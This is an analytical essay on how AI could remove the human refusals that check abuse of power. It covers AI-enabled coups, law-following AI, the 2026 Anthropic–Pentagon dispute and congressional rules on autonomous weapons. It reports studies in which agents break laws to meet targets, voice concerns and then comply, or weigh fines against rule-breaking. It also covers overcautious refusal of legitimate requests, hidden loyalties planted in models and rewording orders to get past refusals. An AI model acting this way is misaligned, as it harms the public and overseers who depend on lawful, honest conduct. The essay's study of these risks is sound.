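The second attack on the boat became public because people who knew about it talked to reporters. A government has always needed many people to commit a large abuse, for example to guard prisoners, read letters or drive tanks, and any of them may refuse, stall, resign or leak. If machines do this work for whoever commands them, that obstacle disappears even if no law changes.

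### What many hands are worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each person needed to carry out an abusive order has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing, and that one refusal stops it. An order that needs n people then succeeds with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is about 8 per cent for 50 people and about 86 per cent for three. Replacing 47 of the 50 people with obedient software makes the order about eleven times as likely to succeed, even though the remaining three are as likely to refuse as before.

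Real people do not refuse independently. Suppose instead that everyone obeys nine orders out of ten, but each person has a 50 per cent chance of refusing the tenth, perhaps because it is an order to shoot at a peaceful crowd. The average refusal rate is still 5 per cent, but an order that needs 50 people is now carried out about 90 per cent of the time, and one that needs three people about 91 per cent. Cutting the workforce from 50 people to three therefore hardly matters, but removing the last three still does, because the orders they would have stopped are the worst ones.

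People are also more likely to refuse an order when they see others refuse. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In one version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum shock. In another, two people working for Milgram posed as volunteers and refused partway through, and only 4 of the 40 real volunteers continued to the maximum.

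A few refusals often don't stop an order, however, because the commander can use someone else. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a battalion of almost 500 German reserve policemen whose commander ordered them to shoot the Jews of Józefów, in Poland, in July 1942. He offered to excuse older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward. More dropped out once the shooting began, and Browning estimates that 10 to 20 per cent of the men assigned to shoot avoided it. That is well above the 5 per cent in the invented example, but the remaining men still killed about 1,500 people that day.

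### When people refused

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against the East German government. The authorities had some 8,000 police, soldiers and militiamen ready, and the country's parliament had endorsed the killings around Tiananmen Square in Beijing that June. But some militiamen had not reported for duty, and three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm. Helmut Hackenberg, the district's acting party chief, telephoned Berlin for instructions. By the time Egon Krenz, a national leader, called back, Hackenberg had told the forces to act only in self-defence and the danger was over. Few people openly disobeyed an order that evening, and the marchers were safe largely because nobody wanted to be responsible for ordering an attack.

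In the Philippines in February 1986, the defence minister and the deputy head of the armed forces broke with Ferdinand Marcos after he claimed victory in a fraudulent election. Huge crowds surrounded the rebels' bases to protect them. Marines in armoured vehicles stopped rather than drive over civilians, a colonel with orders to shell one of the bases stalled, and a helicopter unit changed sides. Marcos fled within four days. He had also lost American support, and the East German leaders could no longer count on Soviet troops, so refusal was not the only cause in either case.

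Officials sometimes refuse for self-interested reasons. The Huston Plan of 1970 for more domestic surveillance collapsed because J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, took his objections to the attorney general. The FBI had used several of the plan's methods for decades and was still running a secret campaign to disrupt political groups. Hoover mainly feared that the FBI would be blamed if the methods became public, and he disliked sharing control with other agencies. His refusal stopped at least the formal plan because Nixon could not easily replace him or do without the FBI.

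On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea, an established democracy, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of them moved slowly and avoided using force, and a colonel told reinforcements not to cross the bridge to the building. Some legislators climbed over a fence to get in. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 of them voted unanimously to lift martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it said the vote had been possible because citizens resisted and soldiers and police acted half-heartedly. The legislature was the decisive check, but fully obedient soldiers might not have given it time to vote.

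### When people obeyed

In May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities arrested him and put another commander in charge, and the army took part in the assault that killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands. Xu spent several years in prison.

Large numbers of officials in democracies have also gone along with abuses. In 1942 the US government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, out of their homes and into camps. This took thousands of soldiers, clerks and guards, and very few refused. Hoover's campaign against political groups lasted 15 years and involved more than 2,000 separate operations, but nobody inside the FBI exposed it. It became public in 1971, when activists burgled an FBI office in Pennsylvania and mailed the stolen files to newspapers.

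People seem most likely to refuse an order when it is plainly violent, the victims are fellow citizens standing in front of them, and others are visibly wavering. Clerks who each handle a small part of a secret surveillance programme see none of this. AI would probably remove the least refusal by replacing them, and the most by replacing people ordered to attack a crowd or close a parliament, or officials who think a secret order is illegal. In 2004, for example, Justice Department lawyers objected to part of the NSA's surveillance programme.

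### Why coups need people to believe in them

A coup needs many people to act together. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh drew on interviews with participants in Ghana's coups and records of hundreds of coup attempts worldwide. He argues that most officers care less about the plotters' cause than about ending up on the winning side and not having to fight their fellow soldiers, so each tries to guess what the others will do. Plotters therefore rush to seize broadcasting stations, because announcing that they have already won can persuade enough officers to go along for the coup to succeed.

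A broadcast can also defeat a coup. In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle ordered soldiers on television and radio not to obey the generals. Conscripts heard him on their transistor radios, many refused to cooperate with rebel officers, and the revolt collapsed within days.

The interview in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) opens with how people stage coups without AI. Davidson wrote the report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, his colleagues at the research organisation Forethought. They argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country, because it removes the need for human support. They describe three risk factors:

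- **Open loyalty to a leader.** Heads of government or military commanders replace staff with AI systems that obey them personally rather than the law or the institution.
- **Secret loyalty.** People who build AI systems give them a hidden allegiance, which survives testing and remains when an army or a ministry starts using them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people in a company or government have far more capable AI than anyone else for tasks such as planning, persuasion and cyber operations, and use it to gain power step by step.

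The report claims that established democracies are also vulnerable. Soldiers and officials in these countries have rarely supported coups, and if that has protected the countries, replacing those people with AI would remove the protection. Singh's research supports part of this argument. In an army of machines that all obey one person, no machine has to guess which side the others will take. But the same reasoning suggests that machines built to uphold the constitution would be safer than human officers, some of whom will join whoever appears to be winning. The risk therefore depends on whose orders the machines accept, and someone has to settle that before a crisis.

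The proposed safeguards follow from the risk factors. AI companies should set rules against helping with coups and enforce them inside the company as well as on customers. They should also let auditors check their AI systems for hidden loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent groups. Governments should adopt principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading companies more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier, so that one corrupted product could not control them all.

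Nobody has carried out a coup of this kind, so the report is a forecast. It is most convincing about personal loyalty, because a leader could secure it through ordinary purchasing and staffing decisions. Secret loyalties would be harder to create because developers would have to hide them from their colleagues and every auditor, though this would be much easier if AI did most of the development. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar also accepted that measures against one kind of power grab might only shift the opportunity to someone else.

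### Guardrails nobody wrote down

Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, extends the argument to everyday government. He lists more than two dozen "implicit guardrails", limits on power that come from having to work through human beings. For example, employees who quit take their knowledge with them. Larger conspiracies are harder to hold together. Aspiring tyrants value loyalty, which often leaves them with less capable staff. Police officers overlook minor offences, so a government cannot easily punish an opponent for every small breach of the law. Even a formal oversight committee depends on workers willing to go around their bosses and tell it what is happening.

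Some of these limits are weaker than Fisher claims. He writes that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, but in Beijing enough of them did. Stanislav Petrov, whom he credits with saving the world in 1983 by refusing to launch nuclear weapons, had not been ordered to launch any. Petrov was a Soviet duty officer who judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm and reported it as one. His case is still relevant because a machine that passed on every warning as instructed would have given Soviet leaders a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

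Fisher reckons that if AI made events move ten times as fast, a four-year presidential term would be like 40 years. Refusal often works through delay, as it did in Leipzig and Seoul, and delay helps only if someone else can act in the meantime. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites Robert Kennedy's belief that the American government would have taken a much riskier course in the Cuban missile crisis if it had had only 24 hours to decide.

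### Would institutions keep up?

Armed forces change slowly. They keep ships and aircraft for decades, and better software will not replace all of the roughly 1.3 million people on active duty in the United States. For years to come, anyone planning a coup would have to reckon with them, which is a good reason to doubt that a coup by robots is close. The slow pace of military change is less reassuring about surveillance, prosecutions or cyber operations, where the work already happens on computers. Rivalry could also speed up automation, since a government that fears its foreign competitors are automating may feel it has little choice but to do the same.

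Another reason for optimism is that many agencies and companies have AI, and almost all of them would lose if one small group took control. Hadshar calls this the main objection to her view. She replies that people may not see what is happening in time, may be busy with a war or mass unemployment, or may accept a share of the new wealth in return for going along. Elections could continue while a few people decided everything important. Her reply has some merit, but each of these failures would have to affect many powerful people at once, including rivals with their own AI and strong reasons to watch each other.

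The objection is much weaker if one project has all the best AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore recommends spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. Hadshar is sceptical of a new Manhattan Project and prefers an international body that contracts with several competing developers. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants a single government project and trusts the chain of command to control it. The history of refusal supports Hadshar's position, because a chain of command restrains its leader only when people in it are able and willing to refuse orders.

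AI could also strengthen legislatures and courts. Fisher wants it to expand their oversight while humans remain in charge, and Hadshar wants lawmakers, judges and investigative journalists to have systems as good as the executive's. But if AI replaces the people who carry out a government's orders, these measures do more to make up for the loss of their knowledge than for the loss of their ability to refuse. South Korea's legislators already knew that troops were in the building. They needed the troops to hold back and the army to obey the vote afterwards. In the superintelligence argument described earlier, nobody is left who could make the executive obey.

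### Machines that refuse

If AI replaces the people who might refuse, developers could try to build refusal into the AI. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law require AI agents in sensitive government jobs to refuse illegal orders. Such agents would be loyal to the officials they work for, but only within the law. The paper calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen". It also proposes that agencies show that an agent is law-abiding before using it, much as the government already bars people with certain convictions from the police and the armed forces.

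Much of the argument that AI removes this restraint concerns punishment. In 2024 the US Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. Their subordinates have no such immunity, so fear of prison now restrains subordinates more than it restrains the president, although he can pardon them for federal crimes. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, point out that soldiers have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order even from the president, whereas an AI agent has no punishment to fear. If AI agents replace the subordinates, there may be nobody who can be prosecuted for carrying out a president's unlawful orders.

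Victims could lose their remedies too. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who has a prisoner's medicine withheld out of spite, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights law that applies to any "person" acting with state authority. But an AI warden is not a person, and the staff it deceived into withholding the medicine did nothing wrong on purpose. In some states the government is also immune, so the prisoner would have nobody to sue.

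The proposal for law-following AI is still at an early stage. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe the technology as only "plausibly desirable". It would also permit many destructive uses because they are legal. The Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans in 1944, so a law-following system would have helped to carry it out. No American statute prohibited the bombing of Hiroshima either, and before 1974 Congress had set few limits on what the CIA could do in Chile. Human refusal protects foreigners poorly, and law-following AI might not protect them much better unless legislatures passed stricter laws on the use of force abroad.

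### Who decides what is lawful

An AI agent that must obey the law needs a way to determine what the law is. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide than to rely on its own reading, because an agent that acted on an eccentric reading could destabilise the legal system. The agent would have to ignore any chance of hiding evidence, intimidating a judge or obtaining a pardon, since these affect whether someone is punished rather than whether the act is legal. Predicting court decisions works badly for national security, because disputes about many of the rules that bind the executive never reach a court.

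In practice the executive usually interprets those rules for itself, through the Office of Legal Counsel. After 2001 the office issued opinions approving warrantless wiretapping and harsh interrogation. Later officials challenged those opinions, whereas an AI system that accepted them would have carried out both practices. But Congress might not have the constitutional power to let an AI system overrule the president's interpretation of the law, a question that O'Keefe and colleagues leave open.

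Giving courts the final say is also risky, because a single ruling could change the behaviour of every law-following agent in the government at once, whereas human officials would argue about it and apply it unevenly. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that three district judges, chosen at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first. This seems the best option, because it keeps the decision outside the executive without giving it to one judge. But the judges could act only if someone with standing brought a case.

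### How AI agents behave now

Current AI systems can read and apply laws well enough, but they do not reliably obey them. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on tasks with a performance target that was easier to reach by breaking ethical, legal or safety rules. Violation rates ranged from 1.3 to 71.4 per cent, with nine of the models between 30 and 50 per cent. In a separate evaluation, models often classified their own actions as unethical. Newer models may do better. The wide range is somewhat encouraging, because it shows that how developers build a model greatly affects how often it breaks rules.

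*Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* describes 2026 tests in which AI agents worked in simulated businesses and received instructions they could not follow without breaking European law on AI or data protection. Neither the law, nor explicit instructions to comply with it, nor the developers' own policies reliably stopped them. When a landlord's agent was told to delay repairs for tenants the landlord considered undesirable, several models refused, but more often a model raised concerns and then delayed the repairs anyway. A human official who objects and then complies may at least remember what happened and tell someone later.

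In another experiment, an AI purchasing agent followed an environmental rule until it learned that inspectors rarely checked and that the fine was only $2,400. It then recommended breaking the rule to save money. This behavior is close to O'Keefe and colleagues' definition of an AI henchman, which obeys the law only when the consequences of breaking it outweigh the benefits.

Models also make the opposite mistake. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models refuse to help people get around rules even when the rules are deeply unjust or absurd, or come from an illegitimate authority. A model that made both mistakes would help an official break the law and refuse to help a citizen resist. The evidence for the two mistakes comes from different tests, mostly on ordinary business or personal requests, so it does not show how a model would respond to an order to arrest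 an opposition leader. Models may recognise such a flagrant order more easily, but a careful official would divide it into pieces that each looked routine.

Even if an AI system nearly always refused unlawful orders, an official could reword an order and try again. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the system refuses 95 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the 50 people stopped the order (92 per cent). If each attempt independently has a 5 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64 per cent. Fifty people who had each received the same order 20 times would have talked to one another, and probably to a reporter.

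The executive could also ask for a model that isn't trained to follow the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) examines the technical obstacles to building law-abiding agents, but even if developers overcame them, whoever controls the training could remove the trait. The company that supplies the AI can then refuse, as Anthropic did when it rejected some of the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that he would go to jail before following an unconstitutional order, according to *The Dictatorship Eval*. He may be sincere, but this restraint depends on the consciences of a few executives instead of thousands of officials, and a government can pressure those executives or switch to another supplier.

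A law could require government AI systems to send every refused order automatically to a judge or an inspector outside the agency. An official who kept rewording a refused order would then risk exposure with each attempt, as Hoover's superiors did each time they asked an agency for something its director did not want to sign.

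## How the checks have worked on military AI in 2025 and 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The dispute that followed is the best test so far of how American checks work on military AI, because it drew in the courts and Congress within months. By early December none of these checks was known to have stopped the Pentagon from using AI in a way it wanted to. But a judge had ruled most of the government's punishment of Anthropic unlawful, and a Senate committee had drafted rules for autonomous weapons that the executive could not rewrite on its own.

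### A supplier refuses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always excluded lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and recorded no concern about it as a supplier until March 2026.

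In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every contract for AI services include similar wording. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and that legislators had not written existing law with AI surveillance in mind.

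At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a risk to the military's supply chain and cut it off, or use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to make it supply Claude without limits. These threats seem inconsistent, because the first treats Claude as a risk to the military and the second treats it as something the military needs.

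Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave agencies that needed time to switch six months. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he signed the formal designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Meanwhile, American forces were using Claude to help choose targets in Iran. Anthropic's limits allowed this as long as people approved the targets.

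The Pentagon had a serious argument that the unelected head of a software supplier should not be able to forbid a lawful military operation under an elected president. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the Pentagon for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses.

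People who distrust the executive also have reason to take this argument seriously. Amodei is not accountable to voters, and a company that can forbid the use of its AI for mass surveillance could also forbid its use in defending an ally the company dislikes.

But the Pentagon could have solved this problem by buying from another company, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The argument also depends on what "lawful" covers. In February, according to the Maryland radio station WFMD, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If he was right, Anthropic's limits would have prevented almost nothing the Pentagon wanted to do. But much of what people would call mass surveillance is legal, including buying location data in bulk, and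 no American law bans autonomous weapons. When the law is unclear, the executive branch's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful.

### What rival suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It allowed its models to be used for all lawful purposes, and the limits in the excerpts it published depend largely on existing rules. For example, the Pentagon may not use the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added that the department would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Elon Musk's company xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's standard for classified work.

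Anthropic's terms were stricter, but it had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. OpenAI said it would run its models in the cloud with its own safeguards and security-cleared employees involved, which might let it notice a forbidden use and block it. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called these safeguards "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, but under OpenAI's published terms, its employees did have little to enforce beyond existing law and policy.

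A supplier's refusal is also easier to get around than refusals by soldiers. If an order needs 50 people, one refusal may stop it, but if four companies can supply a suitable model, the Pentagon needs only one of them to agree. If each company independently had a 50 per cent chance of refusing, an invented figure, all four would refuse only about 6 per cent of the time. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend buying from several suppliers, which is sensible protection against hidden loyalties but makes any one company's refusal easier to ignore.

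Anthropic had some leverage because its models were good. Hegseth told the company that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, saying they were "very close". In April the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model at the time. Hoover had similar leverage over Nixon when he stopped the Huston Plan, but a company loses this leverage once a competitor catches up.

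At most, the refusal kept one company's products out of two kinds of work that the Pentagon said it did not want to do. Its larger effect was to draw attention to a change in policy. Hegseth had published his order in January, but contract wording rarely gets much notice. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), in the Arms Control Association's magazine, links the bills that senators introduced that spring to growing unease about the administration's changes to military AI policy.

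### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws that let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers. Anthropic had to challenge his use of each law in a different court, and it sued in both on 9 March.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which Congress passed after a 2010 review of threats to military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
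| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic on nearly every claim | 25 September 2026, 2–1 for the Pentagon |
| Main grounds | Retaliation for speech, no chance to respond, no evidence of a risk the law covers | Enough evidence of a risk, and a judgement that belongs to the defence secretary |

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, a month after they began. In her final ruling in August, she wrote that the government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated after Trump and Hegseth had announced the ban. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The company produced evidence that it could do neither, and the government offered nothing to rebut it. Government lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than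 any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

That left the claim that the Pentagon could no longer trust Anthropic. Michael's memorandum had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Lin ruled that the administration had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Lin also ruled that the Fifth Amendment entitled the company to a chance to respond before the government acted, and that Section 3252 did not allow Hegseth to forbid military contractors to do unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin rejected one of Anthropic's broader claims, that the measures violated the separation of powers.

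The appeals court was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage the supply of military AI "during an active military conflict" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The ruling fits Posner and Vermeule's view that courts defer in emergencies.

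In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems created a risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas also held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's responsibility. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, and George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson.

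The difference between "an adversary" and "any person" explains some of the disagreement between the courts. A judge could reasonably find that an American company in a political dispute is not an adversary but is still a person able to manipulate its own product. But the wording does not explain why Lin found illegal retaliation in much the same events in which the appeals court found no constitutional violation.

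Critics also dispute how the appeals court read the 2018 law. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, complained in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, had told the judges in May that the Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude if it did not meet the government's needs (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

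On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

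Anthropic lost *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) despite wide support from outside government. The decision lists 15 outside briefs on Anthropic's side, from groups including retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and employees of OpenAI and Google. The Pentagon had one, from Thayer. Harold Koh, who had argued in 2011 that bombing Libya did not amount to hostilities, was one of the lawyers for a group of former national security officials who supported Anthropic.

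The courts moved much faster than they had on surveillance. Lin first blocked the measures within a month, while it took more than 13 years for an appeals court to rule the bulk collection of phone records illegal. Anthropic knew what the government had done to it, could show how much money it stood to lose and could afford good lawyers. A person whose messages an AI system has secretly read has none of these advantages.

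In early March, the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days. The appeals court did not rule until about three weeks after that deadline. The two courts decided how far the government may punish a company for refusing to help. They blocked the broadest measures but left the Pentagon free, for now, to exclude Anthropic from its own supply chain as a security risk. Neither court decided whether the military may use AI to kill without human approval or to monitor Americans.

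Even this partial protection gives democracies some advantage over autocracies. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to support the state's intelligence work, and it is hard to imagine a Chinese AI company publicly refusing the army's terms and then winning in court.

### Rules the executive writes for itself

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It calls for "appropriate" human judgement and requires the Pentagon to test the weapons under realistic conditions, but it does not ban them or require a person to approve every attack. Senior officials must approve many weapons that select and attack targets on their own, once before development begins and again before the armed forces can use them. The deputy secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

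The reviews probably do some good, since an official who has to sign off on a weapon has a reason to ask whether it works. But the directive is executive policy, not a law passed by Congress, and the Pentagon can change it at any time. A foreigner harmed by a weapon that violated the directive would have little chance of enforcing it in an American court.

In a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026, Trump ordered the military to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The memorandum also instructed the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, as Liang notes. In late July there was still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Tan favoured updating the existing definitions. The Pentagon does not appear to have published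 a new version of the directive by early December.

The definition of autonomous weapons matters as much as the rules for them. If the new directive narrowed it, the Pentagon could put some weapons into service without senior review and still truthfully say that it had kept the review. Presidents have similarly narrowed the meaning of "hostilities" in the War Powers Resolution.

Rewriting the Pentagon's policy could also affect the limits in suppliers' contracts. OpenAI's published limit on autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so a weaker policy might weaken the contract. But OpenAI has said the Pentagon must still meet the standards in force when they signed the contract. If so, a company's contract may preserve a public rule after the government drops it, though outsiders have seen only parts of OpenAI's contract.

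The Pentagon began reorganising its forces without waiting for the new directive. On 30 September Hegseth announced a command to bring drone operations together (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later the officials in charge set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). In its 2027 budget request, the Pentagon proposed cutting two-thirds of the funding for the office that oversees weapons testing under realistic conditions. Before the strike on the school at Minab, it had already cut the staff who worked on protecting civilians.

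The court record does not show any officials resisting the ban on Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and several other agencies began to stop using Claude within days of Trump's post. Lin later found the ban unlawful, but few of the people involved had much reason to suspect that it was unlawful, since changing a software supplier looks like ordinary administration. Earlier cases suggest that people will carry out orders of this sort.

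### What Congress has drafted

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June, five days after Trump's memorandum. Its rules for autonomous weapons and military AI, as Liang describes them, would put much of Directive 3000.09 into law and add detail to it:

- Commanders and operators would keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".
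- People would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control if it failed.
- The military would have to keep records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets.
- The Pentagon's testing office would check that systems work against enemies who adapt to them.
- A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- Nobody could use AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

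Deeks observed that only the executive had set substantive rules for its own national security AI, and this bill would change that. The Pentagon could no longer abandon the requirements by revising a directive. The bill would also partly explain what "appropriate" human judgement means. Targeting records could help an inspector find out why a strike went wrong, if the Pentagon let the inspector read them.

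The proposal largely follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. This bipartisan support is encouraging when Congress has often divided by party over the president's use of force. It probably also reflects how much freedom the bill leaves the Pentagon. The committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology.

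Protection against surveillance is the weakest part of the committee's proposal. Its protections for people in the United States are less specific than those in the separate proposals that Democratic senators Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly had introduced. Vague wording is a particular problem because the agencies already have lawful access to so much data, so a ban on unlawful monitoring would add little. A ban on using AI to build files on people from purchased records would do more, because the law now mostly permits that practice.

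The nuclear provision is clearer, but it requires the military to give up little. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments find it easiest to renounce what their generals do not want, as happened with biological weapons in 1969. The committee did not adopt a proposal by Kirsten Gillibrand, another Democratic senator, to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. A president with ten minutes to respond to an attack will probably choose from options already prepared, so software that helps prepare them could have considerable influence even though a human gives the order.

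The House version is much weaker. On 5 June, the same day as Trump's memorandum, the House Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the issues in the Senate draft. The bill is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion. Since Trump had already ordered a rewrite of the directive, the bill would mainly add a list of subjects for the Pentagon to consider.

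Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, compared the two bills in mid-October, when the full House had passed its version but the Senate's was still a committee draft. In early December Congress was still working out the final text. The House's wording on autonomous weapons would leave the executive in control of the rules, while the Senate's would give the Pentagon its first detailed legal obligations on the subject. Those obligations would become law only if Trump signed the bill or two-thirds of both chambers overrode his veto.

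Relations between Congress and the Pentagon had been poor all year. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes public disagreements and frustration over how the department had handled lawmakers' concerns. The Senate committee also recommended that Congress require a command for robotic and autonomous systems, but Hegseth announced his own command before the bill became law. He had changed the Pentagon's policy on AI contracts with one order in January. Almost eleven months later, Congress had protested and proposed limits, but it had not finished its response or blocked anything.

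### What voters could change

If the war with Iran largely explains the Republican defeats of November 2026, the rules on autonomous weapons cannot have decided many votes. Few voters had direct experience of military AI, and those who cared about it could not vote on it separately from the war, the economy and other issues.

The result could still affect military AI, because from January Democrats will lead the committees that write the defence bill and will be able to summon officials and demand documents. The stricter proposals on surveillance came mostly from their party. But to pass any law, they will need Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. Democrats also disagree among themselves about surveillance, and one of them, Jim Himes, tried to renew Section 702 before the new Congress could rewrite it.

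Elections were even slower than Congress. The vote came ten months after Hegseth's order, and new members do not take their seats for another two months. Voters have not yet restrained any military use of AI, but they have changed which members of Congress will be able to try.

### Britain and the European Union

The EU has some of the world's strictest AI laws, but its AI Act of 2024 exempts systems that governments or companies supply or use only for military, defence or national security purposes. The main justification for this exemption is that the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The European Parliament has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons since 2018, but its resolutions are not binding.

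The exemption ends when a government uses the same system for another purpose. If the police use military software to identify people in a crowd, the act's rules on police use apply, including its limits on live facial recognition. Europeans therefore have more protection from police use of AI than Americans do under federal law. The act does not protect foreigners attacked by a European army, and Europeans monitored by an intelligence agency have to rely on national laws and courts, which vary a great deal.

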